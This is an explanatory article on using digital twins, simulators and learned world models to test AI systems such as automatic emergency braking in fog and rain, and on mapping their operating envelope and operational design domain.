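# Digital twins and simulation for testing adaptive AI systems and defining their operating envelope

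## What digital twins, simulations and operating envelopes are

Digital twins and simulations are computer models that engineers use to test machines before, and sometimes instead of, testing them in the real world. Many of the systems they test, including driverless cars, robots, medical controllers and software agents, now run on software that learned its behaviour from data. Testers connect the AI, called the system under test, to a model of its surroundings, vary the conditions and record what it does. Much of this work goes into finding the system's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which evidence shows that it performs acceptably.

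### An automatic brake in fog

Automatic emergency braking, a modest example of such a system, detects that a car is about to hit something and applies the brakes if the driver has not. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, carmakers now fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. The federal standard, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to warn its driver and then stop short of a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in the dark. But testers may not run a trial in rain, or when fog, smoke or ash affects visibility. The track is dry, with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02 (very good grip), the air is between 0 and 40 °C, and the sensors are clean.

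Even this is hard for current cars. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the mandate's main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031.

Suppose a maker wants to show that its brake also works in fog and on wet roads. Tests give good reason to doubt that it does. *New tests show AEB systems need to work better in wet, fog* (ETSC, 2021) describes more than 200 tests by Austrian and Swiss road-safety bodies, in which braking systems did very well by day in clear weather but needed significant improvement in rain, fog and poor light. The German motoring club ADAC has since tested newer cars, six of them according to Avto-magazin's *Megla in dež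 razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026), in a hall that produces rain and fog on demand. Each car drove several times at 30 km/h towards a stationary vehicle or a crossing pedestrian dummy. The Mercedes CLA coped with dense fog, but many of the cars failed to detect the obstacle reliably, according to *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog* by 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies.

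A hall like that can produce the same fog on demand, which nature cannot, but there are still too many combinations of conditions to test. If the maker divides speed into eight steps, fog density into six, road friction into five, lighting into four, pedestrians' clothing into five and their direction of travel into three, there are 14,400 combinations. Five runs of each, at ten minutes a run, would occupy a track day and night for 500 days, and the next version of the software would need the same tests again. Encountering the relevant near-accidents in ordinary driving would take more miles than any test fleet covers. In *Digital Representations in Acquisition Lifecycle Phases*, Sabile, Walton and colleagues (2025) expect secrecy, safety, cost, ethics and environmental limits to rule out comprehensive live testing of many future weapons.

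So most of the 14,400 cases have to run on a computer, with real trials as a check on some of them.

### Models, simulations and twins

A model is a simplified description of a real thing that keeps only the properties someone cares about. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, Zech and David (2026) use "simulator" to mean a program that runs scenarios on such models to predict future states. For example, the formula for a car's stopping distance is a model. A simulation of the braking test advances the car through time in small steps. At each step, it computes what the camera would pick up through the fog, passes that to the braking software, and uses the software's command to calculate the car's new speed and position. The software is usually the real product, and only the car's body and surroundings are modeled.

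A digital twin is a model of one real system or place, which its operators regularly update with data from it and use to inform decisions about it. A simulation of one junction in Graz could be a digital twin if somebody keeps updating it with the junction's current markings, signal timings and traffic, but a simulation of a "typical European town" could not, because it doesn't represent a real town.

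Michael Grieves, a specialist in product lifecycle management (keeping a product's information together from design to disposal), presented the idea behind digital twins in 2002. Each physical product would have a virtual counterpart, and data would link the two. *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems* (Grieves, 2019) dates the first presentation to an industry forum that October, correcting an earlier recollection of a December meeting at the University of Michigan. The idea was called the "Mirrored Spaces Model" and then the "Information Mirroring Model" before Grieves adopted "Digital Twin", a term coined by John Vickers at NASA. A 2010 NASA technology roadmap, quoted by Zech and David, defines a digital twin as a simulation of an "as-built" vehicle that uses sensor updates and fleet history to mirror the life of "its corresponding flying twin". "As-built" matters because two aircraft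 of the same type leave the factory slightly different and then age differently, so a model of the type is a poor guide to the cracks in one wing.

Zech and David trace the history further back, to simulators from the Apollo programme of the 1960s that used data from a spacecraft to judge its condition. Weather forecasters have also long corrected their models with incoming observations. The starting date depends on how strictly one defines a digital twin, and there is still no agreed definition.

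The most common way to distinguish digital twins from other digital models is by the direction in which data flow. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger and Karner, 2018) sorted the manufacturing literature into digital models, digital shadows and digital twins, and defence testers now use much the same scheme. A program that represents a jet engine is a digital model if an engineer measures the engine's wear at each inspection and types in the figures. It is a digital shadow if the engine's sensors send their readings automatically, so that the program always reflects the engine's present state. It is a digital twin if information also travels automatically from the program to the engine, for instance when the program predicts a fault and changes the engine's settings.

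The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a broader definition in December 2023. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a twin as something that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system, is dynamically updated with data from its physical counterpart, can predict, and informs decisions of some value. The committee added that two-way interaction is "central", but a person can be part of that interaction. A tumour model therefore counts as a twin if doctors update it after each scan and consult it before planning the next treatment. Under the stricter rule of Sabile and colleagues, any need for manual data entry or human filtering would make it a shadow instead.

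The broader reading is more useful for testing, because the decision is usually whether to release a product or restrict its use, and people make that decision. Grieves's usage is broader still, since it includes a "Digital Twin Prototype", the design of a product not yet built. The prototype has no physical counterpart from which it could be updated, so it is only a model under the National Academies' definition.

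Many products sold as digital twins do not meet the definition, whichever one is used. Kritzinger and Karner found plenty of work on models and shadows but little on twins. Seven years later, Sabile and colleagues wrote that many so-called twins in defence fell short of the ideal, though they were still useful, and that a fully synchronised twin remained an aspiration for most defence systems. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023) describes a borderline case, in which researchers simulated the fog in a chamber used to test pedestrian detectors. They did this in two ways. The first assumed perfectly steady fog, with visibility fixed at the chamber's target values of 10 metres (dense) or 23 metres (medium), which makes it an ordinary simulation. The second used the visibility that instruments had recorded when each photograph was taken, so the simulated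 fog thickened and thinned as the real fog had. This is closer to a twin, but adding fog to a picture changes nothing in the chamber, so by the data-flow test it is a shadow at best.

The fog simulation may still be good. A plain simulation that someone has carefully compared with reality for its intended use deserves more trust than a constantly updated twin that nobody has checked. Buyers and regulators may wrongly take the label "digital twin" as evidence of accuracy.

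### The envelope and the declared domain

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is a region on a chart, often with airspeed on the horizontal axis and load factor (lift divided by weight) on the vertical axis. The left edge is the speed below which the wing stalls. Because lift grows with the square of speed, the stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor. In a turn at twice the normal load, for example, the aircraft stalls at a speed about 41% higher than in level flight. The minimum safe speed therefore depends on what else the aircraft is doing. The strength of the structure sets the top edge, and a maximum safe speed sets the right edge. Engineers calculate these edges, and test pilots then approach them in small steps.

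An AI system's operating envelope is the same kind of region with more axes. For the automatic brake, these would include speed, visibility, friction, lighting and the pedestrian's clothing. A point belongs to the envelope if the evidence supports acceptable performance there, so someone must first decide what counts as acceptable (for example, no contact in at least 95% of runs) and how confident they want to be. Five successes in five runs would be weak evidence of a 95% success rate, because if the runs are independent, a brake that works only 55% of the time would produce that record about one time in twenty. Supporting a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence takes 59 runs without a failure.

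The operational design domain (ODD) differs from the operating envelope, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The term comes from J3016, SAE International's standard defining the levels of driving automation, and means the operating conditions for which the maker has specifically designed the system, such as types of road, places, weather, time of day and traffic. J3016 covers only systems that drive for sustained periods, which excludes emergency braking, but the concept applies there easily enough. The maker declares the ODD, whereas the envelope has to be shown by testing. If the maker declares fog with visibility down to 20 metres but the tests support acceptable braking only down to 50 metres, the envelope is smaller than the ODD, and customers will be driving in fog where acceptable braking hasn't been shown.

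That difference may exist because the brake fails at 30 metres, or because it works there but nobody has tested it. In the second case, more testing enlarges the envelope without any change to the car.

### Why the limits of a learned system need testing

An engineer can largely calculate a bridge's load limit on paper. If a load P sits at the middle of a simple beam of length L, the greatest bending moment is PL/4, and the load limit is the P at which that moment brings the steel to its permitted stress. The engineer can also safely extend the result to untested loads, since a sound bridge that carries 40 tonnes at midspan will also carry 30.

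As with the bridge, part of the automatic brake's performance can be calculated in advance, including most of the effect of a wet road. Ignoring delays, a car at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. From 60 km/h, that is about 14 metres on the federal test track and about 28 metres on a wet road with μ at, say, 0.5.

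Testers cannot calculate from the design how much fog a system can tolerate, because pedestrian detection typically relies on a neural network. This is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted to fit example images. No single weight represents fog density or the visibility at which detection stops. Testers also cannot assume that a system that handles a hard case will handle an easier one, because what is easy for a person may not be easy for the network.

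Tests of automatic emergency braking, for example, show that reflective clothing can prevent a car from detecting the wearer, which few people would have guessed from the system's design. In October 2026, ADAC tested six cars in the dark. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six stopped in time for an adult in an ordinary safety vest. With other reflective clothing, systems reacted too late or not at all, according to ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026). A year earlier, *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, reported similar problems. High-visibility clothing improved avoidance at night in some cars and caused a complete loss of detection in others. Some of this may be due to optics rather than learning, since a strong reflection can swamp a camera image.

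Conditions can also combine to cause failures that separate tests miss. On that wet road at 60 km/h, the car needs 28 metres to stop, so a camera that detects pedestrians only within 23 metres detects them too late, even if it never misses anyone within that range. The same system could pass separate tests in fog on a dry track and in clear air on a wet one.

### Systems that change after release

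An operating envelope applies to a particular version of a system. Some systems' weights don't change after sale, so the test evidence holds as long as the surroundings stay roughly the same. Other systems stay fixed between periodic updates, when the maker retrains the software and releases a new version. For each release, someone has to decide which of the old results still apply. A continuously learning system changes during use, as a drug-dosing controller might while it adjusts to one patient. Two units that were identical in the factory may behave differently a month later, and testers have no finished version to examine.

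"Adaptive system" covers both systems that are updated periodically and those that learn continuously. Fixed systems are easier to test, but their surroundings still change and their parts wear. The models also become outdated. The National Academies point out that a physical system can enter states far from any its modellers considered when they first checked the twin, so checking may have to continue for as long as the twin is in use.

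### What testers use simulation for

Simulation has four uses in testing, and a simulator that is good enough for one may be useless for another. The most obvious use is mapping limits. Testers vary the conditions, record where the brake stops the car and where it doesn't, and trace the boundary between them. Accuracy matters most near that boundary. A small error in the simulated fog makes no difference when visibility is 500 metres, but may determine the result when it is 30.

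A simulator can be less accurate when it is used to find failures. A search program looks for combinations of conditions that make the system fail, and engineers can restage the worst of them on a track, so a false alarm wastes perhaps an afternoon. However, the search cannot find a failure that the simulator is unable to produce. If the simulator renders all clothing as matt cloth, the search will miss the problem with reflective jackets.

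To estimate how often failures will happen, testers also need an exposure model, which is an estimate of how often each situation occurs in real use. If the brake fails in one of every ten crossings in dense fog, and such a crossing comes up once in a million kilometres, these crossings account for one failure every ten million kilometres. If the exposure estimate is wrong by a factor of five, the estimated failure rate will be wrong by the same factor, even if the simulation's physics is accurate.

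The remaining job is to supply data for training and testing. The PAVIN researchers had 119,772 labelled images in clear air and 51,102 in dense fog, all of which took time to collect in the chamber. A program can add fog of any density to the clear images in far less time, and the labels still apply because the pedestrians' positions don't change. But a detector trained on computed fog may learn features that real fog doesn't have. If its makers then test it on images from the same program, it will score well but may still fail in real fog.

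## How a simulated world is built and kept matched to the real one

Software can add fog to a stored photograph to test whether a detector still finds the pedestrian in it. But braking changes every image the camera takes afterwards, so finding out whether the car would have stopped in time requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change its later inputs.

### One cycle of a closed-loop test

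In the automatic brake example, suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a pedestrian is crossing 40 metres ahead. The simulator keeps a record, called a scene, of where everything is and how fast it is moving. It uses the scene to compute what the car's sensors would pick up: an image for the camera and, if the car has lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), a cloud of measured points. The system under test receives these as if they came from real sensors and commands full braking. A physics model then calculates the result. With a friction coefficient of 0.80, the car loses about 7.8 m/s of speed per second, so after a step of 0.05 seconds it has slowed to 19.6 m/s and moved 0.99 metres, while the pedestrian has walked 7 centimetres. The new positions and speeds make up the next scene, and the cycle repeats. The car stops after about 51 cycles, 25.5 metres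 from where it began to brake.

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a free driving simulator that splits this work between two programs. The server runs and draws the simulated world, and the client runs the driving software, which receives sensor readings and returns steering, accelerator and brake commands. CARLA also reports the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. Testers need those positions to score the run, but they have to keep them from the driving software, which otherwise would not need to detect vehicles and pedestrians itself.

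The length of a cycle can affect the result. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator whose four-camera version generates video in 533-millisecond blocks of 16 frames. The car has to commit to a path for the whole block, so in one comparison NVIDIA let the driving programs replan only once per block, instead of the usual ten times a second. At 20 m/s, a car covers 10.7 metres during one block. If a pedestrian steps out just after a block begins, the simulated car may react later than the real one would.

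### What replayed recordings leave out

The cheaper alternative is an open-loop test, in which testers play a recorded drive to the software and compare its decisions with the human driver's. The sensor data are real and every run is identical, but the software's decisions don't affect where the car goes. Suppose the software drifts five centimetres to the left every second. In replay, each new image puts the car back in the middle of the lane, so the software looks nearly perfect. In a closed loop, it would be out of the lane in about 20 seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction between road users and the ability to recover from a mistake among the things that replay cannot measure. Replay can also be too harsh, because when waiting and going are both reasonable, a score based on the recorded route penalises whichever the human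 driver didn't choose. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also raises this problem.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, checked how much this matters by collecting published scores for the same driving programs in both kinds of test. Among seven programs, distance from the recorded route did not predict closed-loop performance. The program that stayed closest to the route had the second-worst driving score. They also cite an earlier result in which a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration, and no images, matched the best replay scores of its time.

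A newer replay score, which checks whether the planned path causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress, did much better. Its ranking of eight programs correlated at 0.90 with their closed-loop ranking. One very cautious program still fell from third to fifth because the closed-loop test penalised it for driving too slowly. The comparison covered only eight programs, and the closed-loop scores came from CARLA rather than real roads, but a well-designed replay score looks like a reasonable way to discard weak candidates before the expensive tests.

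Some tests are half closed. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car moves freely and receives newly computed images, but the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Their behaviour stays realistic only until the tested car does something the recorded driver did not. If it brakes earlier, for example, the car behind will not react and can hit it.

### Worlds built by hand

CARLA's world is built like that of a video game. Artists modelled 40 buildings, 16 vehicles and 50 pedestrians, then laid out two towns with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road. A game engine draws the scene and calculates the motion. Because the program places every object, testers can repeat a situation and change only one thing, such as the rain, and they know the correct answer for every pixel. This control is very useful for mapping an operating envelope.

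The disadvantage is that the world contains only what somebody has put into it. CARLA had no wheelchair users until a volunteer contributed them in September 2025, according to MattRoweEAIF (2025), in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*. In the original version, a pedestrian hit by a car vanished and another appeared elsewhere, so nobody could test what a car does after hitting someone. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *UniSim*, add that manual work makes such worlds expensive to extend, and that their sensor data look unrealistic enough to need substantial correction. CARLA's graphics improved when it moved to a newer game engine in December 2024 (*CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, 2024), but better graphics do not add missing kinds of object.

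### Worlds reconstructed from recordings

Engineers can drive down a street once with cameras and lidar and have a program reconstruct the scene from the recording, rather than model it by hand. Yang and colleagues' system, UniSim, separates the fixed background from the moving vehicles and represents both with neural networks. Testers can then remove a car, insert a truck or send the tested car along a new path. The program draws each pixel by following a ray from the camera and adding up the contributions of the surfaces it meets. It calculates the lidar's distance readings in the same way, by following each laser beam.

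Many newer systems use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of soft-edged, partly transparent blobs. *WildCity* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about 12 million for each kilometre of street. Each blob has a position, shape, colour and opacity, and a pixel's colour is a weighted sum of the colours of the blobs along its line of sight. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6, it supplies 60% of the colour. One behind it with an opacity of 0.9 supplies 90% of the remaining 40%, which is 36%, and whatever lies further back supplies the last 4%. The program adjusts the blobs until the images it draws match the recorded ones.

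This method of fitting typically produces errors that are invisible from the recorded route but appear when the simulated car moves to one side. From a single viewpoint, a small blob nearby looks the same as a large one far away, and a car that drives straight down a street records few viewpoints that would distinguish them. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) lists the resulting errors as semi-transparent debris floating in the air, missing parts of the background and smeared moving people. Han and colleagues, who reconstructed streets in six American cities, found that every method they compared got worse away from the recorded path.

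A reconstruction can also produce realistic images when its geometry is inaccurate. On a 2.5-kilometre route in Atlanta, Han and colleagues' own method gave the best images and the most accurate depth, but its distances were wrong by 6.6 metres on average. A simulated lidar would have the same error. They used an image-generating network to repair views from off the route, but it can add made-up content where the reconstruction is weak.

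This matters more when a car swerves than when it brakes, because a swerving car leaves the recorded line at once. A car that brakes in its lane stays on the line and only moves along it more slowly, so a reconstruction works fairly well for testing automatic braking.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that generates what a system would sense next, given the scene so far and the system's actions. In February 2026 the American robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the same form as its own sensors. The general video training helps because Waymo's cars have never recorded many of the situations it wants to test. Its published examples include a tornado,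 a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

Engineers can control the model in three ways. With action control, the generated world responds to the car's driving inputs, so engineers can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone ahead. Layout control sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. Language control changes the weather or time of day, or creates a whole scene from a description. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would have received.

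Waymo argues that purely reconstructed scenes break down when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one, and that its model stays realistic on such routes. Its announcement supports this with video clips but gives no measurements. NVIDIA measured the effect with its own world model. It replayed routes chosen by driving programs in both a Gaussian-splat reconstruction and the generated world, then compared the videos with real recordings. Near the recorded route, the two were about equally realistic. Further away, the reconstruction's realism fell sharply, while that of the generated video changed much less.

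NVIDIA's model generates each block of video from random noise in two steps. Four inputs guide it: a first photograph, a text description, a memory of recent frames, and a simple diagram of the lanes with a box for each road user. An ordinary simulator updates the diagram as the car moves, and the network turns it into images that look like a street.

One fault of generated worlds is drift, in which errors accumulate because each block builds on earlier ones. *HelloWorld* (2026) notes that in a closed loop the driving software and the world model both move steadily away from recorded data, since each relies on the other's output. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, a statistical measure of the difference between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. An earlier training method reached 409.2. Developers are extending the usable length,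 and *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows 45-second, seven-camera sequences with lane markings and signs intact.

The picture and the simulator's records can also disagree. NVIDIA's engineers wanted to insert unusual animals and obstacles by editing the first photograph, but the diagram contained no box for them, and the video came out distorted. They retrained the model to continue an object's motion without a box. An inserted animal now moves plausibly, but unless something else tracks it, the simulator has no position for checking whether the car hit it.

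Language is also an imprecise control. A tester looking for the limit of the automatic brake needs to set an exact visibility, such as 30 metres, and "foggy" does not specify one. World models are most useful for rare cases such as an elephant or a tornado, but few or no real recordings of these exist to check the result against. Speed is a smaller problem. The four-camera version produced 12 frames a second on one NVIDIA GB300 processor, short of the 30 it needs for real time, but reached 48 on four processors.

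Developers increasingly combine these methods. The September 2025 version of CARLA can render reconstructed scenes and restyle its hand-built ones with a generative model. *Apollo World* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Baidu, generates camera and lidar data from a diagram of the scene, or from a Gaussian reconstruction where one exists. Using a reconstruction bases the data on a real street, while the diagram lets the car drive beyond the reconstructed area and complete simulated trips from an origin to a destination without a reset.

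### Road users that react

Realistic images are of little use if the other drivers behave unrealistically. In the original CARLA simulator, cars followed simple rules for keeping to a lane, obeying lights and avoiding collisions. Pedestrians wandered the streets, guided by a map that favoured pavements and crossings over open road.

Baidu's system learns how road users behave from recorded traffic. At each step, it predicts the next movement of all road users together, based on their recent motion, their destinations, the road and what the tested car has just done. It chooses each road user's movement from 2,048 short movements taken from real drives, with separate collections for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. If the tested car pushes into a gap, the driver behind can slow down, and the tested car then has to deal with that response.

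Small mistakes in such predictions build up, so Baidu also trains the model on its own simulated traffic, with heavy penalties for collisions. During a test, the software checks every predicted movement for collisions, leaving the road and stalling. If a movement fails, a conventional planning program takes over until the predictions pass again. These measures keep the traffic orderly, but real drivers sometimes crash into each other, so a car tested among road users that almost never make mistakes may look safer than it is. Testers can switch off the planner or ask for more aggressive driving, but they must then decide how much aggression is realistic. Simulated customers for testing language-model agents raise the same difficulty.

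### Replacing simulated parts with real ones

Engineers start with a fully simulated test, then replace the simulated parts with real ones, one after another. They usually name each stage after the real part they add to the loop.

| Stage | Driving software | Onboard computer | Car | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Design version | Simulated or absent | Simulated | Simulated |
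| Software-in-the-loop | Real code | Simulated or absent | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real code | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real code | Real | Real | Mostly simulated |

Each replacement can expose a fault that the earlier stages could not. For the automatic brake, the design version might be a detection network running on a large workstation. To fit the network into a car, engineers often store its weights with fewer digits, which can change what it detects in thick fog. A software-in-the-loop test can reveal this change. The real computer might take 0.2 seconds to process an image instead of the expected 0.05, and at 20 m/s the car travels three metres further in the extra time. In the real car, the brakes take time to build up pressure, and the body pitches forward, tilting the camera.

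The later stages are slower and more expensive because real hardware cannot run faster than real time. So in the fog example, most of the computer runs would be software-in-the-loop tests.

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese test site that covers the last two stages. In a preliminary test, a real onboard computer can drive a virtual car through simulated traffic. Real cars then drive on the site among virtual vehicles, whose positions they receive by radio. For dangerous manoeuvres, the site also has driverless targets with foam bodies. When a safety driver takes over, the software can continue in simulation to show whether it would have handled the situation without the driver.

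Because the car receives the virtual vehicles' positions as data, this method tests its decisions and braking, but not whether its camera would have detected those vehicles. Real and virtual objects must also share a clock and a map. The simplest of the site's timing methods is accurate to 10 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 m/s moves 20 centimetres. Roadside sensors track cars that carry no special equipment and keep each car's virtual copy within 10 centimetres of its real position.

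### Updating a twin with measurements

Those virtual copies come close to a digital twin, because measurements keep correcting them. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Real2Sim" for feeding real data back into a simulation in this way. Since measurements contain errors too, a twin should not just copy the latest reading. A common solution is the Kalman filter, which combines the model's estimate with the measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more certain.

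Suppose a twin of a road holds a friction coefficient of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10. It has started to rain, and a passing car measures 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The filter first calculates a gain, the fraction of the difference by which it will move the estimate:

gain = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.8

new estimate = 0.80 + 0.8 × (0.60 − 0.80) = 0.64

new standard deviation = √((1 − 0.8) × 0.10²) ≈ 0.045

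The new estimate lies closer to the measurement because the measurement was more certain than the earlier estimate, and it is slightly more certain than either. By the formula v²/(2μg), the braking distance from 20 m/s rises from about 25.5 to 31.9 metres. Values within two standard deviations of 0.64 give distances from about 28 to 37 metres, so a test that used only 0.64 could pass a brake that fails on the actual road.

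Between measurements, the filter should increase the uncertainty of its estimate, because the road may have changed. Without that increase, a second reading from the same sensor would have a gain of 0.44 and a third 0.31. After months of readings on a dry road, the twin would hardly respond to the first ice. Engineers have to choose the rate of increase, and a poor choice makes the twin respond too slowly to real changes or too strongly to sensor noise.

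*Test and Evaluation of AI/ML Enhanced Digital Twin* (2025) applies a variant of this method to a small satellite's chassis and a rocket engine. Its filter discards any measurement that is less certain than the twin's prediction. A standard filter would still use such a measurement, and would give a friction reading with a standard deviation of 0.20 a gain of 0.2. Discarding such data is risky if the twin is overconfident, and the paper notes that a twin built from little data may appear to have low uncertainty. At the load where the chassis reached its failure threshold, the updated twin predicted a deflection of 0.0704 mm, and the measured value was 0.0735 mm. The error is about 4%, not the 0.14% the paper reports, and is about twice the 2.14% uncertainty it gives for the twin.

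A twin's model must also run fast enough for live updates. Zech and David describe a twin of a port structure whose detailed physics model was too slow for this. The twin's makers ran that model under many loads and trained a neural network on the results. The network now predicts the structure's behaviour from sensor readings in real time, but it may be unreliable under loads unlike those it was trained on.

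Updating a twin's parameters cannot add a cause that its model leaves out. Suppose a road is dry, with a true friction coefficient of 0.80, but a fault delays the car's brakes by half a second. From 20 m/s, the car then needs 35.5 metres to stop. If the twin models friction but not the delay, repeated stops from that speed will lower its friction estimate to about 0.57, and the filter's uncertainty estimate will shrink with every stop. The twin will then predict the stopping distance correctly at 20 m/s, but at 10 m/s it will predict 8.9 metres when the car needs 11.4, and at 30 m/s it will predict 80 metres when the car needs 72.

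Engineers can detect this by looking at the errors that remain after updating. If the model is sound, they should scatter around zero at every speed. Here the car would always stop later than predicted at low speeds and earlier at high ones. An engineer can tell from that pattern that something is missing, but still has to work out that it is a delay and add it to the model.

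## Mapping the conditions in which the system works

Suppose the maker of the automatic brake declares that it works "on urban roads, in rain and moderate fog, by day and by night". Nobody can test this claim as it stands, because it doesn't define "moderate fog" or "works". Testers first have to turn the claim into numbers, then find the values at which the system passes.

### From a declared domain to a test case

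The international standards body ISO (2023) publishes a common list of conditions for this purpose, ISO 34503, which has three main branches. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, junctions and surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, lighting, connectivity and particulates such as fog. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the tested vehicle itself. The standard mainly concerns self-driving cars, but its headings suit the brake too. Under each heading, the maker includes or excludes conditions and sets measurable limits, so "moderate fog" might become "visibility of at least 20 metres".

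A car may meet conditions that its maker did not declare in its operational design domain (ODD). ISO calls the conditions where the car will be used the target operational domain, and expects that no practical ODD will cover all of them. It therefore asks for tests outside the ODD as well as inside it and at its edge.

A list of conditions contains no events, so testers also need scenarios. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed three levels of detail that the industry still uses. For the brake, they might look like this:

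| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words | A pedestrian crosses in front of the car on a wet road in fog |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Speed 5–30 m/s, visibility 10–200 m, friction 0.3–0.8 |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Speed 20 m/s, visibility 50 m, friction 0.64 |

Testers can run only concrete scenarios. A logical scenario can also contain rules that link its parameters, such as requiring an overtaking car to be faster than the car it overtakes. ISO has since added an "abstract" level between the functional and logical levels. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) points out that "concrete" can mean either that the parameter values are fixed or that the path of everything that moves is fixed. In a closed-loop test, testers can fix the starting values, but the paths depend partly on what the tested car does.

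A scenario becomes a test case when testers add pass and fail criteria, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that a car that never moves would pass tests that look only at safety. Such a car would meet the criterion "no contact with the pedestrian", for example, and so would a car that braked to a stop for every shadow.

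A score that combines safety and progress can rank a program that crashes above one that stops. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested seven driving programs in the CARLA simulator. Each program approached a gap between two parked cars, which was narrowed in steps until it closed. CARLA's usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Where the gap was too narrow, SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2, while the three programs that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. The paper instead measures each gap, labels it passable or blocked, and gives credit for passing cleanly through a passable gap or stopping in front of a blocked one.

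When nobody knows the right answer, such as the exact steering angle for a snowy bend, testers can compare two of the system's answers. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used an image generator to add snow to pictures of a road, and expected the steering to stay nearly the same. In a simple driving simulator, breaches of this rule gave warning of 141 out of 196 crashes, but also raised 72 false alarms in 480 other cases. The check is therefore useful for screening but too unreliable to decide whether a system passes. Testers also need to choose the rule carefully, since a car in snow should stay in its lane but slow down.

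Regulators will not always set the pass/fail criterion. The UN's draft rules for automated driving rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a March 2026 meeting report that accompanies UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

### Conditions that depend on each other

Aviation uses the ODD in much the same way. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends the definition to any AI-based system and to each machine-learning component inside it. A network that finds the runway in a camera image would therefore have its own ODD, separate from the aircraft's.

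Christensen and co-authors, at the German Aerospace Center, stress that an ODD should include how its parameters depend on each other as well as their ranges. For example, a safe landing speed varies with the weather, so an ODD that lists only a range of speeds and a range of winds also allows combinations that no pilot would fly.

Experts find many of these relations hard to write down, so the German team derives them from recorded data. The simplest way is to draw the tightest convex surface around the recorded points, but this can take in too much. If the points form a crescent, the surface also encloses the empty space inside the curve. The team instead gives every recorded point a small zone of influence, whose strength α falls from 1 at the point towards 0 far away, and combines them:

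α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If two recorded flights each give a condition a strength of 0.6, the combined strength is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition belongs to the ODD if the combined strength exceeds a set threshold. The resulting ODD describes well where the data came from, but it is not yet an operating envelope.

### Why testers cannot run every combination

With ten parameters at five values each, a full grid needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs. At one minute a run, one computer would take almost 19 years. A thousand computers, which a large company can afford, would finish in a week. But five values are very coarse. For example, runs at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 m/s would only narrow the brake's limit to a 5 m/s interval. With ten values for each parameter, even a thousand computers would need 19 years.

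The number of runs becomes a problem well before ten parameters. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a program that follows or overtakes a slower car. They first varied both cars' speeds and the distance between them, using eleven values for each, which took 1,331 runs. When they added wind, friction and the car's position in its lane, they needed 19,800 runs, even after cutting two of the original parameters to five values. Keeping all eleven values would have taken 95,832 runs.

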